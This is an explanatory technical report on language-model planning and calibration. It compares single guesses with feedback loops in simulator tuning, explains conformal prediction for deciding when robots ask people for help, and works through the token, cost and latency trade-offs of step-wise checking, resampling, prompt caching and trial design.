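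*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared single guesses with repeated trials. Five language models each tuned one setting at a time, such as the grid resolution, in 11 physics simulators. A single guess met the accuracy requirement in 45% to 62% of tasks, depending on the model. With up to ten trials and an error measurement after each, the range was 66% to 81%. Feedback helped most when the requirement was strict. The average success rate for single guesses fell from 64% at the loosest requirement to 39% at the strictest, while the rate for repeated trials fell only from 73% to 71%.

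The models' trial and error still used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as a plain scan through about 20 settings. The models often chose a finer resolution than necessary as a safety margin. Bayesian optimisation succeeded about as often as the models but used more computation, partly because it tended to try extreme settings early.

When only one setting is unknown, the model should, as Cao and colleagues recommend, call a scanning program instead of choosing each trial itself. Scanning is impractical for the cancer simulation because 20 values for each of ten inputs would give about ten trillion combinations.

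### Why the direction of an error helps

Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1 and any value within a window of width 0.01 is acceptable. If a checker returns only yes or no, each rejection rules out very little, and the search may take about 100 trials. If it returns "too high" or "too low", each trial can halve the remaining range, so seven trials are always enough.

Knowing the size of the error also helps the model choose the next input. For ages 50 to 54 in the logged run, an input of 0.40 made the cancer rate about 23% too low, and 0.25 made it 19% too high. A straight line between these two results crosses zero near 0.32, close to the final value of 0.295. The model can also see which inputs to change if the errors are listed by age group, whereas errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

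*The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (2024) makes the general case for directional feedback, using numerical problems and constrained writing tasks. A plan validator's error messages don't indicate in which direction to change the plan.

In the cancer experiment, part of the language model's advantage may come from the extra information it received. It used eight signed errors, while BAxUS and Nelder-Mead worked from the total error alone. A conventional least-squares method could also have used the signed errors, but the researchers did not test one. It would need about 11 runs to measure the effect of each input, then roughly one run per correction.

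### Slow simulations and hybrid methods

The language-model loop took four to seven times as long as BAxUS because the simulation was fast and generating text was slow. The researchers ran the model on their own hardware. They estimated that a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, would cost about €0.10 per proposal, or €1.60 per calibration.

A slower simulation can reverse the time comparison. Suppose that BAxUS takes B seconds and the language-model loop takes L seconds, and that each simulation run then becomes s seconds slower. The totals become B + 110s and L + 16s, which are equal when

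s = (L − B) / 94

If BAxUS took two minutes and the loop took ten, an extra five seconds per run would make their times equal. With an extra minute per run, BAxUS would take 112 minutes and the loop 26, assuming runs happen one after another.

Cosmological simulations are slow, so the number of runs matters. Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations*, had a language model tune up to 12 parameters so that the simulated clustering of matter fitted a target. In 20 experiments, the model needed a median of 8.5 full simulations, compared with 17.5 for Bayesian optimisation. The search stopped once the difference from the target was no larger than the expected statistical noise, which is a less arbitrary criterion than a manually chosen tolerance.

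The model also had a guide to tuning the simulation, its source code and a fast approximate simulator, none of which the Bayesian method used. Tirapongprasert and Ho did not test how much each of these contributed. As in the cancer experiment, a good fit did not guarantee correct inputs. Some parameters ended up further from their true values than they started, because different combinations of values produced the same clustering.

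A system can also combine a language model with a numerical method. In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026), a study of a process for making microchips, a language model proposes settings from a summary of the errors. This helps most at the start, when a learned statistical model has too few results to be reliable. In *G-Sim*, the language model designs the simulator's structure and a numerical method fits its parameters.

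### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

When no program can measure an error, a system can still decide whether to act on the model's choice or ask a person. Language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so a fixed rule such as "act above 90% confidence" does not guarantee a particular success rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses past cases to find a threshold with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robot planning in a system called KnowNo.

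KnowNo first needs a calibration set of N situations. In each one, the model lists four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". A person marks the correct option. The program then records f(x)_y, the probability that the model gives to option y in situation x, and computes a score for the correct option:

score = 1 − f(x)_correct

A high score means that the model gave the correct option little probability. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate ε. The program sorts the scores and takes the one in position k, counting from the smallest, where

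k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If this score is q, the prediction set for a new situation contains every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. The robot acts if exactly one option remains. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose, and it stops if none of the remaining options is right.

For example, suppose that there are nine calibration cases and the acceptable failure rate is 20%. The model gave the correct options probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15. Here k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is 0.60, so the threshold is 0.40. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, when only the plastic one is safe, could then face any of these cases:

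| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Other options together | Prediction set | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Plastic | Acts correctly |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | Plastic, metal | Asks which bowl |
| 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | Empty | Asks for help and stops |
| 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | Metal | Acts wrongly without asking |

The last row is possible because the method limits how often the correct option is missing but does not eliminate such cases.

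### What the guarantee covers

The basic guarantee is

P(correct option is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee holds if the new situation and the calibration cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any position among the N + 1 scores, so its chance of being among the k smallest is at least k/(N + 1). In the example, this is 8/10. The guarantee still holds if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but the robot will then ask for help more often.

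The probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new situations, so a threshold set from a small calibration set can cover the correct option less often than intended. With nine cases, there is a 7% chance that the threshold will cover it less than 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter setting so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of calibration sets. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating to about 89%. Labelling the 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for plans with several steps.

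A guarantee about the prediction set extends to the task only if the person answers correctly, the text describes all the relevant objects, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. In a test in an office kitchen, a mobile robot chose correctly in 87% of cases, above the 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks because it could not always carry out the chosen action.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to the robot's unaided actions. In the kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases and acted alone in the other 33%. If all the permitted failures (15% of cases) occurred when it acted alone, up to 45% (0.15/0.33) of its unaided actions could be wrong without violating the guarantee. Anyone deploying such a system should measure this error rate directly.

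An average success rate can hide frequent failures on difficult inputs, and *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for every individual input is impossible without strong assumptions. Retrying can also invalidate the guarantee, because a program that keeps generating new options until only one passes the threshold is no longer following the procedure it calibrated.

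### Plans with several steps

Small error rates compound across steps, so a separate guarantee for each step is not enough for a whole plan. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the acceptable failure rate among the steps, so that a ten-step plan with a 15% limit allows 1.5% per step. This correction is always valid, but *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that it is too cautious when errors tend to occur together.

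KnowNo instead treats a whole plan as one calibration case. The plan's confidence is the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action at any step:

f(plan) = min over t of f(xₜ)_correct

A plan's confidence is the lowest probability among its correct actions, so a plan whose three correct actions have probabilities of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.45 has a confidence of 0.45. The lowest probability passes the threshold exactly when all of them do, so the robot can apply the same threshold to each step without knowing the later steps.

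The guarantee still holds if a wrong action leads the robot into situations unlike those in the calibration set. The robot acts wrongly only after a prediction set has missed the correct action, and the method already counts the whole plan as a failure when that happens. As long as every prediction set contains the correct action, the robot stays on a correct path like those in the calibration set, with a person's help where needed.

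In a test with a real robot arm that sorted three food items, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Without help, the success rate was 38%. A simpler method that added options until their total probability passed a limit completed 72% of the tasks, but it asked for help at 72% of steps and in every trial.

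### Training the model to ask less often

One way to reduce the number of questions is to train the model for this use. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, fine-tuned a small model, Gemma3-1B, on simple tasks in a grid world. During training, the program repeatedly recalculates the threshold δ and adds a penalty to the usual training objective. If the correct action passes the threshold, the penalty is

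max(0, p_wrong − δ)

where p_wrong is the highest probability given to any wrong action. Otherwise, the penalty is zero. The model therefore learns to choose the correct action first and to exclude the alternatives afterwards. In practice, the program uses a smooth approximation to this rule.

| Success target | Steps needing help, ordinary fine-tuning | Steps needing help, CoFineLLM | Missions with no help, ordinary fine-tuning | Missions with no help, CoFineLLM |
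| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Before any fine-tuning, the model needed help at every step when the target was 95%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from ordinary training. The special penalty adds less, and almost nothing at the strictest target. With CoFineLLM, raising the target from 85% to 96% increased the share of steps needing help from 1% to 13%.

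In 80 missions with a different grid and different objects, CoFineLLM needed help at 6% of steps and succeeded in 98.1% of missions. The formal guarantee did not apply to these missions because they came from a different distribution.

### Calibrating the checker

The same method can apply to a checker whose judgement is uncertain. Resampling with an unsound checker lets more wrong plans through, and asking a person about doubtful cases is one way to limit this. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* by Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), a robot control program proposes several movements, a learned simulator predicts their results, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. The vision-language model then acts as the checker by choosing the description that best fits the user's request, or "none of the above".

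If the prediction set contains one movement, the robot performs it. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the user meant. If it contains only "none of the above", a person guides the robot by hand, and the system uses the correction to improve its control program. The system treats an unclear request differently from a lack of skill because asking the user a question can't fix a lack of skill.

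To make the checker less confident, Yuan and colleagues first have it list what the user might have meant. If a user asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, the list has to include the possibility that the user is left-handed, so "none of the above" remains a possible answer when every proposed movement uses the right-hand hole.

In ambiguous cases, calibration and clarifying questions raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated checker, a difference of only three trials out of 20. On a cup-sorting task, people had to intervene in 6% of the steps on average, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in. The coverage guarantee assumes that the written descriptions match what the movements would do, so an error in the learned simulator could still lead the checker to approve a bad movement.

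A system can also consult a stronger model before it asks a person. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a method that accepts an answer only when it is the only one in the prediction set, and otherwise passes the question on. But no threshold can help if none of the candidate answers is acceptable, so *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) estimates the lowest failure rate that a given number of samples can support, and offers a guarantee only above that level.

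## Tokens, money and waiting time

Checking every action can use a hundred times as many tokens as asking once for the whole plan, because each call resends everything that came before it. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, so it often costs only about ten times as much. Most of this expense is avoidable. In a 2026 experiment with simulated robots, a model wrote short programs that carried out several steps and checked them. This method took half as many calls, solved more tasks, and cost less than half as much on the tasks that both methods solved.

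### A worked example

Suppose a task description takes 2,000 tokens and the answer, a plan of 40 actions, takes 600. One attempt then uses 2,600 tokens. All figures in this example are illustrative, not measured.

With step-wise checking, suppose that the model writes 100 tokens per turn, for a brief comment and a tool call, and the simulator returns 150. Every later call resends those 250 tokens. If the prompt has P tokens, each turn adds d tokens and the run takes n calls, then

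input tokens = nP + d·n(n − 1)/2

For this task, that is 40 × 2,000 + 250 × 780 = 275,000 input tokens. The model also writes 4,000 tokens, for a total of 279,000, or 107 times as many as one attempt uses.

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. If the plan had 80 actions, a single attempt would use 3,200 tokens instead of 2,600, but the step-wise run would need 950,000 input tokens, about three and a half times as many as before.

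Token use grows in the same way with feedback prompting, but with the number of attempts instead of the number of actions. If each retry adds the failed plan and 50 tokens of feedback to the prompt, ten attempts use about 55,000 tokens, compared with 26,000 for ten fresh attempts. Both use far fewer tokens than one step-wise run.

Waiting time follows a simpler rule:

time = calls × delay per call + output tokens / writing speed

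Suppose that each call has a delay of 0.8 seconds before the first word appears, and the model then writes 100 tokens a second. If the checker's own running time is negligible, the two methods compare as follows:

| | One attempt | Step-wise run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls | 1 | 40 |
| Input tokens | 2,000 | 275,000 |
| Output tokens | 600 | 4,000 |
| Time | 7 seconds | 72 seconds |

### Prompt caching

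When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token. With prompt caching, the provider stores these results and reuses them if a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. The model must recompute everything from the first token that differs.

A step-wise loop suits caching because each prompt is the previous one with text added at the end. In the example, only 11,750 of the 275,000 input tokens are new. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the whole input costs as much as about 38,000 tokens at the normal price.

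Actual prices add a small charge for storing text. Anthropic's *Pricing* page for October 2026 gives a storage rate of 1.25 times the input price for five minutes or twice the input price for an hour. Reading stored text costs a tenth of the input price on most of its models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for September 2026 gives 1.25 times for storage and a tenth for reading. At those prices, the example would cost:

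| Model | One attempt | Step-wise, no caching | Step-wise, with caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.005 | $0.30 | $0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.02 | $1.18 | $0.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $0.05 | $2.95 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.05 | $2.95 | $0.61 |

Caching reduces the price ratio from 59 to between 8 and 12. It does not discount output tokens, and on Fable 5.1 the 4,000 output tokens account for almost half of the total price with caching. A builder who already uses caching may therefore save more by asking for shorter comments than by shortening the prompt.

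Short prompts may not qualify for caching. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the minimum length is typically between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. With a minimum of 4,096, the first nine calls in the example would be too short to store, and the input would cost the same as 62,000 fresh tokens instead of 38,000. Stored text expires after five minutes to 24 hours, so a loop that waits ten minutes between calls for a robot or a simulation needs more than the shortest storage time.

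Lumer and colleagues measured the savings from caching on a research task in which a model repeatedly searched the web, with 40 sessions per model for each way of caching. With the best setting for each model, caching cut the cost by 41% to 80% and the delay before the first word by 6% to 31%. Caching mainly saves money, because it does not speed up the writing. Even a 31% shorter delay would save only ten of the 72 seconds in the example.

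In the same tests, storing the whole conversation was sometimes worse than storing only the fixed instructions. For GPT-4o, it made the first word arrive 9% later than with no caching. The researchers recommend caching only stable text, but their fixed instructions took 10,000 tokens and accounted for most of the possible savings. In the planning example, the history soon outgrows the 2,000-token prompt. If only the prompt were stored, the input would still cost as much as about 205,000 fresh tokens, so a step-wise planner should normally store the history as well.

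### How a loop loses its discount

Caching can fail unnoticed. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agent systems. Of these, 108 produced no error. Most of those 108 made the program slower and more expensive, though some made it misreport its cache use.

Caching often failed because a value changed on every call, such as the exact time at the top of the instructions. It also failed when tools or messages appeared in a different order each time, or when code turned caching on only for models with certain names. In one system, a component that rebuilt the instructions on every turn raised the cost by about 75%. The provider's response normally includes the number of cached tokens, so a builder can check that this number rises from call to call.

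Another defect arose when a program deleted old images from the conversation to save space. This changed text that the provider had already stored, so the provider had to process everything after it again. The same thing can happen to a planner that keeps only recent history. Suppose that the program in the example keeps the last ten turns and drops the rest:

| | Whole history | Last ten turns only |
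| --- | --- | --- |
| Input tokens | 275,000 | 166,000 |
| Cost, in fresh tokens | 38,000 | 86,000 |

Dropping old turns cuts the token count by 40% but more than doubles the cost of the input, because once the program starts deleting, the stored text matches only up to the end of the original prompt. Trimming rarely and in large blocks would be cheaper, since each deletion breaks the match only once.

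### When retries cost as much as step-wise checking

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, finding a valid plan takes 1/p attempts on average. Each attempt in the example takes 6.8 seconds, and a step-wise run takes 72. Even if the step-wise run always succeeds, the average times are equal only when

6.8 / p = 72, so p ≈ 9%

Above that success rate, writing whole plans and checking them is faster on average. The break-even success rate for monetary cost is between 8% and 12% at the cached prices in the table. For the raw number of tokens, it is about 1%. If the step-wise run succeeds only half the time, and a failed run takes as long as a successful one, all these figures halve.

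Two methods with the same average waiting time can differ greatly in their worst cases. At p = 9.4%, half of all tasks would have a valid plan within seven attempts, or 48 seconds, but about one in twenty would need more than 30 attempts and over 200 seconds. A step-wise run in this example always takes 72 seconds, which may suit a user who needs a predictable wait.

The calculation also applies only to tasks of similar difficulty. In the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, the average success rate of 41% is far above the break-even point, but a hard task (p = 0.02) would take 50 attempts on average, or 340 seconds. A low limit on attempts therefore saves time as well as tokens.

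### Why measured ratios differ from the example

Göbel, Lorang and colleagues measured a 5.7-fold difference in tokens per solved task. This is far below the 107-fold difference in the example, partly because their whole-plan method often needed many attempts.

Reasoning tokens can change the comparison even more. Suppose the model writes 5,000 reasoning tokens before a whole plan but 100 before each action, and the calling program leaves this reasoning out of later prompts.

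| | One attempt | Step-wise run | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens without reasoning | 2,600 | 279,000 | 107 |
| Tokens with reasoning | 7,600 | 283,000 | 37 |
| Seconds without reasoning | 7 | 72 | 11 |
| Seconds with reasoning | 57 | 112 | 2 |

The break-even success rate for time rises from 9% to 51%. A model that thinks for a minute before answering is slow to resample, so retrying has the greatest advantage with fast models that give short answers. If the model reasons at length before every action, the step-wise run also becomes much slower.

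Several smaller factors also affect token use and waiting time. Tool descriptions make the prompt longer, and Anthropic adds 496 tokens of its own instructions to each Claude Haiku 4.5 request that offers tools, or nearly 20,000 tokens over 40 calls. A model may double the number of calls by asking for the list of legal actions before each move, or reduce it by submitting several actions in one call.

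Published timings confirm that the number of calls is a poor guide to waiting time. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that work with both images and text. On one task, finding a chair in a simulated home, Gemini 4 took 437 seconds over 17 rounds and DeepSeek's model took 406 seconds over 65, so Gemini's rounds were about four times as long on average. Across 157 planning tasks, the median time per task ranged from 57 seconds for DeepSeek to 300 seconds for Qwen-Max. These times include running the tools as well as the model, and a quick run may have failed early.

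### PyRUA-Lean: checking without another call

Deciding whether to continue often doesn't require calling the model. If a robot arm has to move above a bowl, grasp it and lift it, a program can check that each movement worked before starting the next one. It needs to call the model only when something unexpected happens.

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with PyRUA-Lean. GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots in two ways. With ordinary tool calling, it nearly always requested one operation per call, and every movement returned three camera images. With PyRUA-Lean, it wrote a short Python program that could combine operations, test their results and retry a failed step. The model received only the text and images that the program requested.

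Both versions had the same basic robot operations and the same limit on model calls. They attempted 700 tasks once each.

| | Tool calling | PyRUA-Lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved, all 700 tasks | 63.1% | 71.7% |
| Model calls per task* | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Input tokens per task* | 788,000 | 276,000 |
| Cost per task* | $1.63 | $0.74 |

*Average over the tasks that both versions solved.

PyRUA-Lean used 49% fewer calls and 65% fewer input tokens than tool calling. It cost 55% less, a smaller saving than in input tokens, partly because tool calling re-sent more old text and so benefited more from the caching discount.

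Token use grew as the formula predicts in one recorded task, in which a robot had to move a bowl from a stove to a plate. Tool calling succeeded on its 17th call, after 816,000 tokens and 33 images. PyRUA-Lean succeeded on its sixth, after 156,000 tokens and five images. With tool calling, the first call used about 20,000 tokens and the 17th about 70,000. A prompt that starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 3,500 per call would also total 816,000 after 17 calls. For 20 calls, the formula predicts 1.07 million tokens. The full tool-calling run, which included three calls after the task was done, used 1.04 million.

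PyRUA-Lean solved 96 tasks that tool calling did not, compared with 36 the other way round. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but better recovery from errors explains only part of it. In 52 of the 96 cases, tool calling had used up its calls. In about a quarter of the other 44, both versions relied on the same learned grasping program, which happened to work for PyRUA-Lean and fail for tool calling.

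The savings also depend on the kind of task and on whether the accounting includes failures:

| Kind of task | Tool calling solved | PyRUA-Lean solved | Token ratio, tasks both solved | Token ratio, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabletop tasks, one arm | 83.0% | 94.0% | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Tabletop tasks, two arms | 60.0% | 69.2% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Kitchen, single skill | 78.9% | 86.7% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
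| Kitchen, several stages | 34.4% | 39.4% | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The ratios are tool calling's tokens divided by PyRUA-Lean's. On the single-skill kitchen tasks, the average cost, including failures, was $0.94 with tool calling and $0.96 with PyRUA-Lean. Dividing by the success rates gives $1.19 and $1.11 per solved task, a small saving for PyRUA-Lean. One learned operation often completed most of a task, and PyRUA-Lean's longer instructions offset part of the saving.

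Si and colleagues did not compare waiting times in this experiment because the delay on their shared connection varied too much between calls. In a separate test of 2,100 runs with different robot operations, PyRUA-Lean averaged 25.7 calls, 12.7 minutes and about $2.40 per run. It solved 1,061 of them, which works out to about $4.80 per solved run. Each call took an average of 30 seconds, including the robot's simulated movements, compared with 1.8 seconds in the worked example.

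For a PDDL task, the equivalent would be a short program that applies an action, reads the result and continues only if the action succeeded. The checks must be reliable, because the model no longer receives each result. A program that checks the wrong thing could carry out several bad steps before anyone notices.

### What failures cost

A run ends when it reaches the goal, so a failed run often continues until it reaches a limit. On the Embodied Agent Arena, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 126 of 157 planning tasks. Its successful runs averaged about 116,000 tokens and its failed runs about 591,000, or 5.1 times as many. The 31 failed runs used more than half of all tokens.

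Tokens per solved task have to include those failures:

116,000 + (31/126) × 591,000 ≈ 262,000

This is more than twice the figure for successful runs alone. For the other nine models, which solved fewer tasks, failed runs used between 64% and 94% of the tokens.

The fivefold ratio is not a general rule, because the number of tokens used in failed attempts depends largely on the limits the builder sets. Most of the tokens Astra used in failed attempts came from 13 tasks in which a simulated person had to find an object, walk to it or sit on it. Those tasks allowed up to 101 rounds and two million tokens, whereas several other sets allowed eight rounds and 320,000 tokens. Outside those 13 tasks, failures used only 19% of Astra's tokens. In a set of household tasks with the tighter limit, Astra's failures used slightly fewer tokens than its successes.

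Limiting the number of calls could save many tokens in failed runs. In one such run, Gemini 4 searched for a potted plant for 73 rounds, mostly by turning and walking, and wrote in every action description that it could see no plant. The run used 1.95 million tokens, more than 99% of them input. Because each call uses more tokens than the last, stopping halfway saves more than half the tokens. In the worked example, stopping after 20 of the 40 calls would use 87,500 input tokens, about a third of the total.

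A tight limit also stops some runs that would have succeeded. Si and colleagues used their records to calculate how often runs would have succeeded if all of them had stopped at a given number of tokens. With a limit of 564,000 tokens per task, PyRUA-Lean's success rate on the one-arm tabletop tasks would have fallen from 94% to 83%. Tool calling needed a limit of 3.18 million tokens to reach the same 83%. A builder can make this calculation from saved logs before choosing a limit, although a model told about the limit might behave differently.

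The stopping rule can also depend on progress rather than a fixed total. A program can stop when a state repeats, when several calls in a row change nothing, or when fewer calls remain than the shortest possible plan requires.

### M-Plan: hints only after a mistake

Some systems get advice from a second model before every action. In *M-Plan*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared one such system, HiPlan, with their own, which gets a hint only after a mistake. On PDDL tasks, a mistake is an action that is invalid or repeats the previous one. The hint describes the current state, the next milestone, what is missing and what to try.

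The tests used PDDL tasks about mixing drinks, stacking blocks, moving balls and changing tyres, as well as ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B. ReasoningBank, a system that reuses lessons from earlier tasks, gives no hints during a task.

| System | PDDL tasks solved | Tokens per PDDL task | Tokens per solved PDDL task | ALFWorld tasks solved | Tokens per ALFWorld task |
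| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiPlan, hint at every step | 22.2% | 210,000 | 950,000 | 94.3% | 90,000 |
| M-Plan, hint after a mistake | 52.8% | 170,000 | 320,000 | 99.3% | 30,000 |
| ReasoningBank | 23.9% | 70,000 | 290,000 | 69.4% | 40,000 |

M-Plan used about a third as many tokens as HiPlan per solved PDDL task. Fewer hints cannot explain the whole difference, because M-Plan also stores information from earlier tasks and gives the model advice at the start. M-Plan took fewer steps too, and dividing tokens by steps gives similar figures for the PDDL tasks, about 7,600 per step for M-Plan and 8,000 for HiPlan. In ALFWorld, M-Plan used about half as many tokens per step as HiPlan, which is the clearest evidence that constant hints increase token use.

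The hints were still worth having, because without them M-Plan's success rate on the PDDL tasks fell from 52.8% to 41.1%. This supports giving help only when the checker detects a problem, rather than always or never.

ReasoningBank used slightly fewer tokens per solved PDDL task than M-Plan, but solved less than half as many tasks. Liu and colleagues rank M-Plan first on token efficiency with a formula that gives extra weight to a high success rate. A builder who can hand unsolved tasks to a planner might prefer ReasoningBank, while one without a fallback would probably prefer M-Plan.

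### Fewer calls and smaller messages

In the worked example, submitting several actions at once saves the most. If the model sends five actions per call and the simulator returns only the final state, 40 actions need eight calls. Each turn adds more text, say 310 tokens instead of 250, but the total falls from 279,000 tokens to about 26,000, and the time falls from 72 seconds to 19.

Larger groups of actions increase the chance that an early mistake makes the rest useless. If one action in twenty is illegal, a group of five is error-free 77% of the time and a group of ten only 60%. In training records from Si and colleagues, the small model Qwen3.5-4B typically wrote nine programs in one call, before seeing the result of the first, and solved 18.8% of new tasks. After training, it wrote one program at a time and solved 44.1%. The training also changed other habits, so the experiment does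 not isolate the effect of grouping. Groups are safer when the program checks each action and stops at the first failure.

A simulator can also return only the facts that have changed. Stacking a block changes a handful of facts, however many blocks are on the table. If this reduced the simulator's reply from 150 tokens to 30, the example would need 181,000 input tokens instead of 275,000. The saving is larger in tasks with hundreds of objects. However, a model that receives only the changes has to keep track of the full state, and it should be able to request that state when unsure.

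Giving a model less information can lower its success rate without saving many tokens. In one version of their tool-calling system, Si and colleagues returned images only on request. Success on the one-arm tabletop tasks fell from 83.0% to 68.5%. On tasks that all the tested versions solved, the model made more calls and used about as many tokens as before. PyRUA-Lean needed images less because its programs could measure positions and check results.

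Another option is to discard the history and send only the rules, the goal and the current state. In a PDDL task, these are enough to determine which actions are legal and what remains to be done. With a 2,000-token prompt, 40 calls would need 80,000 input tokens, and the total would grow in proportion to the length of the plan instead of its square. Putting the state last allows the rules and the goal to stay in the cache. The program also needs to record visited states, because the prompt no longer shows whether the plan has returned to an earlier one.

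### Parallel attempts and cheaper processing

Whole-plan attempts do not depend on each other, so a system can run them at the same time. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 and the system allows five.

| | One after another | All at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a valid plan | 92% | 92% |
| Average tokens | 6,000 | 13,000 |
| Average time | 16 seconds | 7 seconds |

Running attempts in parallel roughly doubles the token use and halves the wait. The system can return the first plan that passes the validator and cancel the other attempts, which saves some money if the provider stops charging when a request ends. Step-wise checking cannot be sped up this way within a single run, because each action depends on the result of the previous one.

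Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for requests that they can process in batches at a time of their choosing. Independent attempts can all go in one batch and wait once, whereas a step-wise run of 40 actions would need 40 waits in succession. Both companies also offer a faster mode on some models at twice the usual price. For a step-wise run, making fewer calls will often save more time than the faster mode, and it also lowers the bill.

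## Testing the arrangements on one's own tasks

The best arrangement depends on the domain, the model and the budget, so a builder may need to run a trial. If two methods disagree on 30% of tasks, a trial of about 230 tasks is enough to detect a ten-point gap. Detecting a three-point gap, like the one between resampling and step-wise checking in the PyPDDLEngine experiment, takes more than a thousand tasks even in favourable conditions.

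### The formal model and the checker

The domain file should stay fixed throughout the trial, because changing a precondition partway through changes what counts as a solved task. Every arm should send its final plan to the same validator. In their guidelines, *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) warn against building the check into the code that solves the task. Such code may never test whether the plan uses only allowed actions.

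A planner can supply valid plans for testing the checker. Deleting an action from one of these plans, changing an object or cutting off the last step usually makes it invalid. Some altered plans still work (a truck can load two packages in either order), so a second validator or a person should confirm which plans are valid.

If the checker rejects all n bad plans in a test, the 95% upper limit on its error rate for plans of that kind is roughly 3/n. With 300 bad plans, that is 1%. If only one attempt in ten is valid, about 8% of accepted plans would still be wrong at that rate.

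A language model is a poor substitute for the validator. As *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) points out, a judge that cannot solve a task may also fail to recognise a correct solution.

The text given to the model needs a separate check. Katz and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a language model translated the action `get-pop`, meaning to fetch a soda, as "get population of an object". They also note that some planning libraries, when preparing a problem, discard facts that never change, such as the map of a maze. A planner no longer needs those facts after that step, but a model choosing one action at a time may need them.

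### Generating the tasks

Public benchmark tasks may be in the model's training data, so the trial should use new ones. Task generators exist for more than 50 PDDL domains. They can produce the same task twice under different object names, so a program should remove these duplicates.

Tasks should cover several ranges of plan length, such as up to 10 actions, 11 to 20, 21 to 40 and 41 to 80. Plan length is a more reliable measure of difficulty than the number of objects. Katz and colleagues describe a hypothetical test with up to 20 blocks but plans of at most ten actions. No plan could move more than five blocks, so the larger tasks would hardly be harder. If a planner measures the lengths, tasks it cannot solve should stay in the trial as a separate group, because dropping them would favour the solver arm.

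A builder can make unsolvable tasks by changing solvable ones slightly, for example by lowering a server's capacity below its required load, and should then use a complete planner to confirm that no plan exists. It is useful to include several kinds of impossible task because models handle them differently. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% of tasks with contradictory requirements but only 16% of those that lacked a necessary tool. GPT-5 refused 80% and 75%, respectively. The benchmark uses a language model as judge, so these rates are less certain than a validator's would be.

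The test should also include some tasks with the names changed. Katz and colleagues caution that meaningless or misleading names may cause errors unrelated to planning, so results for the renamed tasks should go in a separate row. For a builder, the most useful names to test are those the system will have to handle in practice, such as part numbers.

Prompts and retry limits should be tuned on one set of tasks and tested on another. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 benchmarks for AI agents and found that only five had, or planned, a suitable set of held-back tasks. The top system on one web benchmark used rules written for that benchmark's tasks, including the address format of user profiles on one site.

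### The arms and what each comparison measures

A trial needs at least four arms, plus a solver if one can handle the tasks. All should use the same model and task description.

| Comparison | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| One-shot prompting and resampling | The value of a checker with extra attempts |
| Resampling and feedback prompting | The value of the error message |
| Feedback prompting and step-wise checking | The value of checking before the plan is complete |
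| Any of these and a solver | The value of leaving the search to a program |

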